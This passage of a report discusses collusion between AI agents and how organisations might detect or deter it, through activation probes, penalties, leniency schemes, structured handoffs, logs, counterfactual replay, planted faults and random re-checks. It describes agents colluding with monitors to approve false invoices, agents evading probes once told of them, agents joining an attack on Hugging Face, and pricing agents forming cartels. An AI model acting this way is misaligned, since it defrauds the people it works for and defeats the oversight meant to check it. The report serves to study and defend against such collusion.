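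These failures may reflect the game more than the probes. Agents that merely practise unverified acceptance are not hiding anything, so a probe for secret collusion arguably should find nothing. The results still show that an organisation cannot expect one detector to catch both problems. They leave open whether a probe would catch agents that decided to deceive their overseer without being told to.

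Agents may also behave differently when they know about the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was examining their internal state, the probe's recall fell from 87% to 71%. Resetting the detection threshold recovered much of the loss. Nobody has tested these probes on agents that have learned to avoid them in training.

### Who can use these tools

All these tools need the model's activations while it works. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can record them, and Xu and colleagues estimate that detection adds only about 0.2% to the model's response time. A company that rents a closed model over the internet normally receives only its text. The developer could run a probe for the customer, but the customer would then depend on the developer to report problems with its own product.

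The studies described here trained their probes on open-weight models, so there is no direct evidence of how well probes work on leading closed models. An outside auditor may also lack the access needed to use them, just as Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model in the OpenAI incident.

The need for access to activations also conflicts with the advice to use an actor and a monitor from different developers. Each model then needs its own probe, and if both models are closed, neither developer can record activations from the other's model. Methods that compare agents' activations directly, such as Molinari and Bettineschi's, work only when all the agents are copies of the same model. An organisation that chooses two different models to reduce shared error may therefore have to rely on other evidence of collusion, such as logs and repeated checks of the work.

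## Proposals for applying anti-collusion measures to AI agents

A company that cannot record its models' internal activity needs other ways to find or prevent collusion. Regulators and employers have already devised many measures against collusion among people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts these measures into five groups and proposes AI versions of each. The table gives one example per group.

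| Group | Used on people or firms | Proposed for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 for a price cartel | Deduct points from a learning agent for the steps that led to a collusive result |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the truck cartel | Spare the first agent that reports the collusion and hands over its logs |
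| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen bids in electricity markets for suspicious patterns | Audit agents at random and replay their decisions under changed conditions |
| Market design | Buyers take sealed bids, so that bidders cannot react to each other | Have agents submit their answers once, without seeing each other's |
| Governance | Independent monitors sit in on the evaluation of construction bids | Keep the team that tunes the agents from setting the thresholds for detecting collusion |

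Idowu and colleagues expect four main obstacles. First, it is hard to attribute a collusive result to a particular agent or to the training that produced it. Second, an operator can copy, alter or restart an agent with almost no effort, so a penalty on one version may have no effect on the next. Third, honest cooperation can look like collusion, especially between models with similar training. Fourth, agents that learn from penalties may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to collude.

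The ease of copying an agent matters most in markets, where a firm may want to bring back an agent that a regulator has banned. An employer harmed by collusion has no such motive, but if it replaces the agent with a fresh copy, that copy has the same weights and may collude again.

Collusion is hard to tell from cooperation. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that two pricing agents may both charge high prices without being in a cartel. In a cartel, an agent that undercut the other would face price cuts in return, but prices can be similarly high when neither agent would retaliate. Likewise, a monitor that approves 98% of an actor's work may be colluding, or the work may be good. To find out which, an auditor would have to plant flaws in some of the work and see whether the monitor still approves it.

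### Who is responsible for each control

Reid and colleagues add a way to work out who can apply each control, which the mapping lacks. When all the agents belong to one organisation, it is responsible for every control. Where several organisations' agents meet on a shared platform, each organisation watches its own agents, a joint agreement sets out everyone's duties, and the platform looks for patterns across all the agents. On the open internet, nobody can impose rules on everyone, so an organisation can do little more than restrict its own agents and treat the others as untrusted.

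If a company uses one agent to prepare a payment for ventilation repairs and another to approve it, the company can inspect both. But if the repair firm uses an agent to send its invoices, the company has no right to that agent's records unless a contract provides one. This gap could matter because vendors were often accomplices in the frauds ACFE surveyed.

Reid and colleagues recommend *structured handoffs*, in which agents pass work to each other using a form with fixed fields. In one of their examples, a chatbot asks a booking agent in ordinary prose for a trip to Sydney. The booking agent wrongly assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. On a form, the empty fields for airport and class would have stopped the booking. Forms also leave agents less room to negotiate privately, but a monitor can still be lenient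 without negotiating.

The framework also calls for a log of every action, message and handoff, a separate identity for each running copy of a model, and a named person responsible for each agent. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation signs its own part of the log. A signature shows who vouched for a record but doesn't prove that the record is true. For example, Punjab National Bank's executives could have signed their misleading reply to the central bank.

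### The facts about people behind each measure

Mandatory leave exposes a fraud when the fraud needs regular attention and the stand-in knows nothing about it. An AI agent's fraud may need just as much attention. Punjab National Bank's guarantees, for example, would have needed constant renewal even if an agent had issued them. But an agent's stand-in may know everything the absent agent knew if both can read the same stored notes. OpenAI's agents found access material that earlier agents had left behind. An organisation would therefore have to bring in a different model, block its access to the old one's notes, and keep it in place until all pending transactions had cleared. It could replace agents this way far more often than a bank can send traders on leave.

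A hotline works only if a bystander notices something wrong and is conscientious enough to report it. Many AI systems have no bystanders, although an organisation can add some. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying a bounty to agents that report suspicious behaviour by their peers, or adding agents whose only job is to watch. Whether such an agent reports anything depends on its training. Most of the longer-standing agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, while the agents that Cahyono questioned answered honestly even when doing so hurt their partner. Routinely questioning every agent may work better than waiting for one to come forward.

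A fine works on people because they have a future to lose. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition for deterrence:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ profit from colluding.

If collusion earns 10 and the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty has to be at least 40 to deter it. But if only one agent in ten is still running when the penalty arrives, and agents care about nothing that happens after they stop, the penalty has to be at least 400.

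Some agents do respond to penalties. In an experiment that builds on the mapping by Idowu and colleagues, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of models run rival firms, which could divide two products between them instead of competing. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban made no reliable difference, but severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs when a program monitored the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions.

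The agents were told to maximise profit over many rounds, so fines worked directly against their goal. An agent with a different goal might ignore them. The program also punished signs of market division, and the researchers used market division to measure collusion. Part of the measured fall in collusion could therefore come from agents avoiding those signs rather than colluding less.

A penalty during training changes the agent itself, so it does not depend on fear. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs colluded less as the penalty rose, and hardly at all once it was large. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep safety monitors' scores out of training, since agents might learn to evade the monitors. These proposals conflict, but a developer could perhaps train against one detector and keep another out of training to check whether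 collusion has really fallen.

Leniency programmes depend on accomplices who have an agreement they can confess to and who fear that someone else will confess first. Two models that judge gently because of similar training may have no agreement. Competition authorities created leniency programmes because they could not see inside the firms, but an employer with complete logs may learn little from a confession.

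One variant of leniency, which Idowu and colleagues take from a proposal by Banerjee, may be more useful. A marketplace promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the other sellers retaliate. In theory the promise is enough to make sellers compete, and the marketplace never has to pay. An employer could similarly promise to restore a monitor's score if actors mark it down for rejecting their work.

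Rotation works against collusion when colluders need time to build trust. Copies of one model may not need that time, and many newcomers in Cahyono's experiment soon picked up the lax habit. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested a different kind of newcomer, a seller that set its prices at random. Adding this seller lowered prices more than deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, and a written warning was the least effective of the three measures. Garra describes the evidence as preliminary, and it comes from a single model. The random seller could not learn to go along with the others, which suggests bringing in reviewers that keep no memory of earlier dealings with the actor.

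Some governance measures apply to the people who run the agents, so they rely on the same facts about human behavior as measures against collusion among employees. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on how many claims the agents close should not set the monitor's threshold, however the agents behave.

### Complete logs

Software can record everything that agents send each other, which no office could do for its staff. Protecting the confidential data in these records and reading them is probably more expensive than storing them, and a single decision may be spread across the records of several agents. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a completed job, and why. If the reviewers take too long or miss a handoff, the records are not much use for oversight.

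A complete log can still be misleading, because the reasons an agent writes down may not be why it made its decision. For example, a monitor might write that it approved a payment because the invoice matched the contract, when it would have approved the payment even if they hadn't matched.

### Replaying a decision with one thing changed

An investigator can test that explanation by restoring the monitor to its state before the decision, changing the invoice so that it no longer matches, and running the monitor again. This test is impossible with a human budget holder, who would remember the first invoice.

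The comparison has to include replays in which nothing changes. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well models diagnose failures, using 62 failed runs of agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. A second model chose one step and replaced the agent's action, and the original agent continued from there five times. As a placebo, the researchers also replayed the original action five times. When they replayed an unchanged action at a random step, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though the researchers had picked runs that tended to fail. Without the placebo, an investigator would attribute some of these chance successes to the correction.

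The same logic applies to a suspected side deal. Suppose a monitor approved a false invoice after receiving a private message from the actor. The investigator replays the decision 50 times with the message and 50 times without it. The monitor approves the invoice in 35 of the replays with the message and 10 of those without it, so the message raised the approval rate by 50 percentage points, from 20% to 70%. Comparing the single original approval, counted as 100%, with only the replays that lacked the message would wrongly suggest an increase of 80 points. The 50-point increase does not prove collusion, since an honest message explaining why the supplier had changed banks could have the same effect.

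Replay also partly addresses the problem of attribution. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the responsible agent as the one that took the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. This definition suits honest mistakes better than collusion. If an actor submits a false invoice and a monitor knowingly approves it, correcting either step would prevent the loss, but only the actor counts as responsible under this definition because it acted first. If two monitors approve the invoice and one approval is enough, correcting either monitor's decision alone would not prevent the loss. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a method for dividing responsibility between steps that jointly affect the outcome. This method could assign half to each monitor, but it was validated only on synthetic cases.

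The usefulness of a replay depends on how accurately it restores the original situation. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the difference came from harmless variations in printed text, such as login expiry times.

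Both ways of restoring one run passed all the checks, but when Liu and Lu added the same new instructions to each restored version, the app created a playlist in one and refused in the other. The two versions had stored different login details, which the checks did not cover. This is more worrying for an investigator, who could change one thing, get a different result and easily blame the change.

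The computing needed for a replay depends on how much has to run again. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that rerunning a whole task takes a lot of computing and that the results are hard to interpret, because later steps can differ for unrelated reasons. It instead compares single decisions with the earlier steps held fixed. Replaying one approval takes little computing. Each diagnosis in *ReplayRCA* needed ten continuations, including the placebo, of runs that had originally averaged 66 steps, and the models used between about 1,400 and 42,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per diagnosis. Replaying real work also requires a safe copy of the company's systems, so that repeated runs don't send real payments again.

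Skill at explaining failures is a poor guide to choosing a monitor. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45 points when it saw whole failed runs, but by only 31 points when it had to step in during the same runs without knowing that they would fail. The other three models that Canale and Soulis tested both ways showed no clear difference. All the agents were making honest mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how well these models would recognise collusion.

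### Planted faults and random re-checks

Planting known faults is the most direct way to test whether a checker is checking at all. Reid and colleagues add a variation that uses real cases. Reviewers with plenty of time establish the right answers, and the organisation compares these with what its overseers caught under their normal workload. The difference shows how much the overseers miss because of their workload. The organisation can also deliberately disrupt the links between agents, for instance by delaying a message or corrupting a result, to see whether the other agents notice or pass the error on.

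Someone has to write convincing faults and make sure that none of them leads to a real payment. A small test also gives only a rough upper limit on the checker's miss rate. A checker that misses 5% of faults has about a 5% chance of stopping all 60 in a test, since 0.95<sup>60</sup> is about 0.046. Stopping all 60 therefore makes a miss rate much above 5% unlikely, but 2% or 3% remains possible. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, and it does not rule out collusion.

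Re-checking real approvals at random avoids that last problem, provided that the second reviewer has no part in the collusion. The expense rises with the share of work re-checked. If an organisation re-checks a share *a* of approvals and the second reviewer recognises a share *h* of the bad ones, the average number of bad approvals up to and including the first one caught is

1 / (*a* × *h*).

If 5% of approvals are re-checked and 80% of the bad ones among them are recognised, it takes an average of 25 bad approvals to catch one. If each were an $18,000 invoice, the company would have approved $450,000 in false payments by then, so it makes sense to re-check large payments more often. If the logs are complete, another model can then review everything the same pair of agents has approved, which would take human auditors months.

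Two honest reviewers may judge a borderline case differently, so disagreement between them is not evidence of guilt. Their agreement can also be misleading if both make the same mistakes, and using models from different families reduces the risk of shared mistakes only slightly.

### Markets are not workplaces

Idowu and colleagues call their work conceptual and have not tested the full range of measures they propose. They drew most of their human examples from cartels and public procurement. The experiments by Garra and by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used simulated markets.

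Economists can calculate roughly what prices would be if sellers competed as they are supposed to, but there is no equivalent figure for how often an honest monitor would approve an actor's work. Keeping sellers from communicating also does little harm. An actor and a monitor are supposed to work together, so a monitor that cannot ask the actor a question may reject good work or approve work it does not understand.

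A workplace is in some respects easier to protect from collusion than a marketplace. Reid and colleagues note that a firm usually profits when its pricing agents collude, so marketplace rules have to compel the firm to monitor them. An employer bears the loss itself when its actor and monitor agents collude, and it can read both agents' logs without anyone's permission.

Reid and colleagues also question whether management structures made for people suit agents at all, since those structures were designed around human limits that agents may not have. There is little experience to go on, because in mid-2026 the companies they consulted rarely connected several agents on purpose, apart from coding agents that hand parts of a job to helpers.

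The measures can also interfere with each other. Idowu and colleagues mostly discuss them one at a time, but acknowledge that restricting communication between agents might make it harder for an agent to report collusion. An organisation that introduces fixed forms should therefore include a field for raising concerns, and send its contents to someone other than the agent that receives the form.
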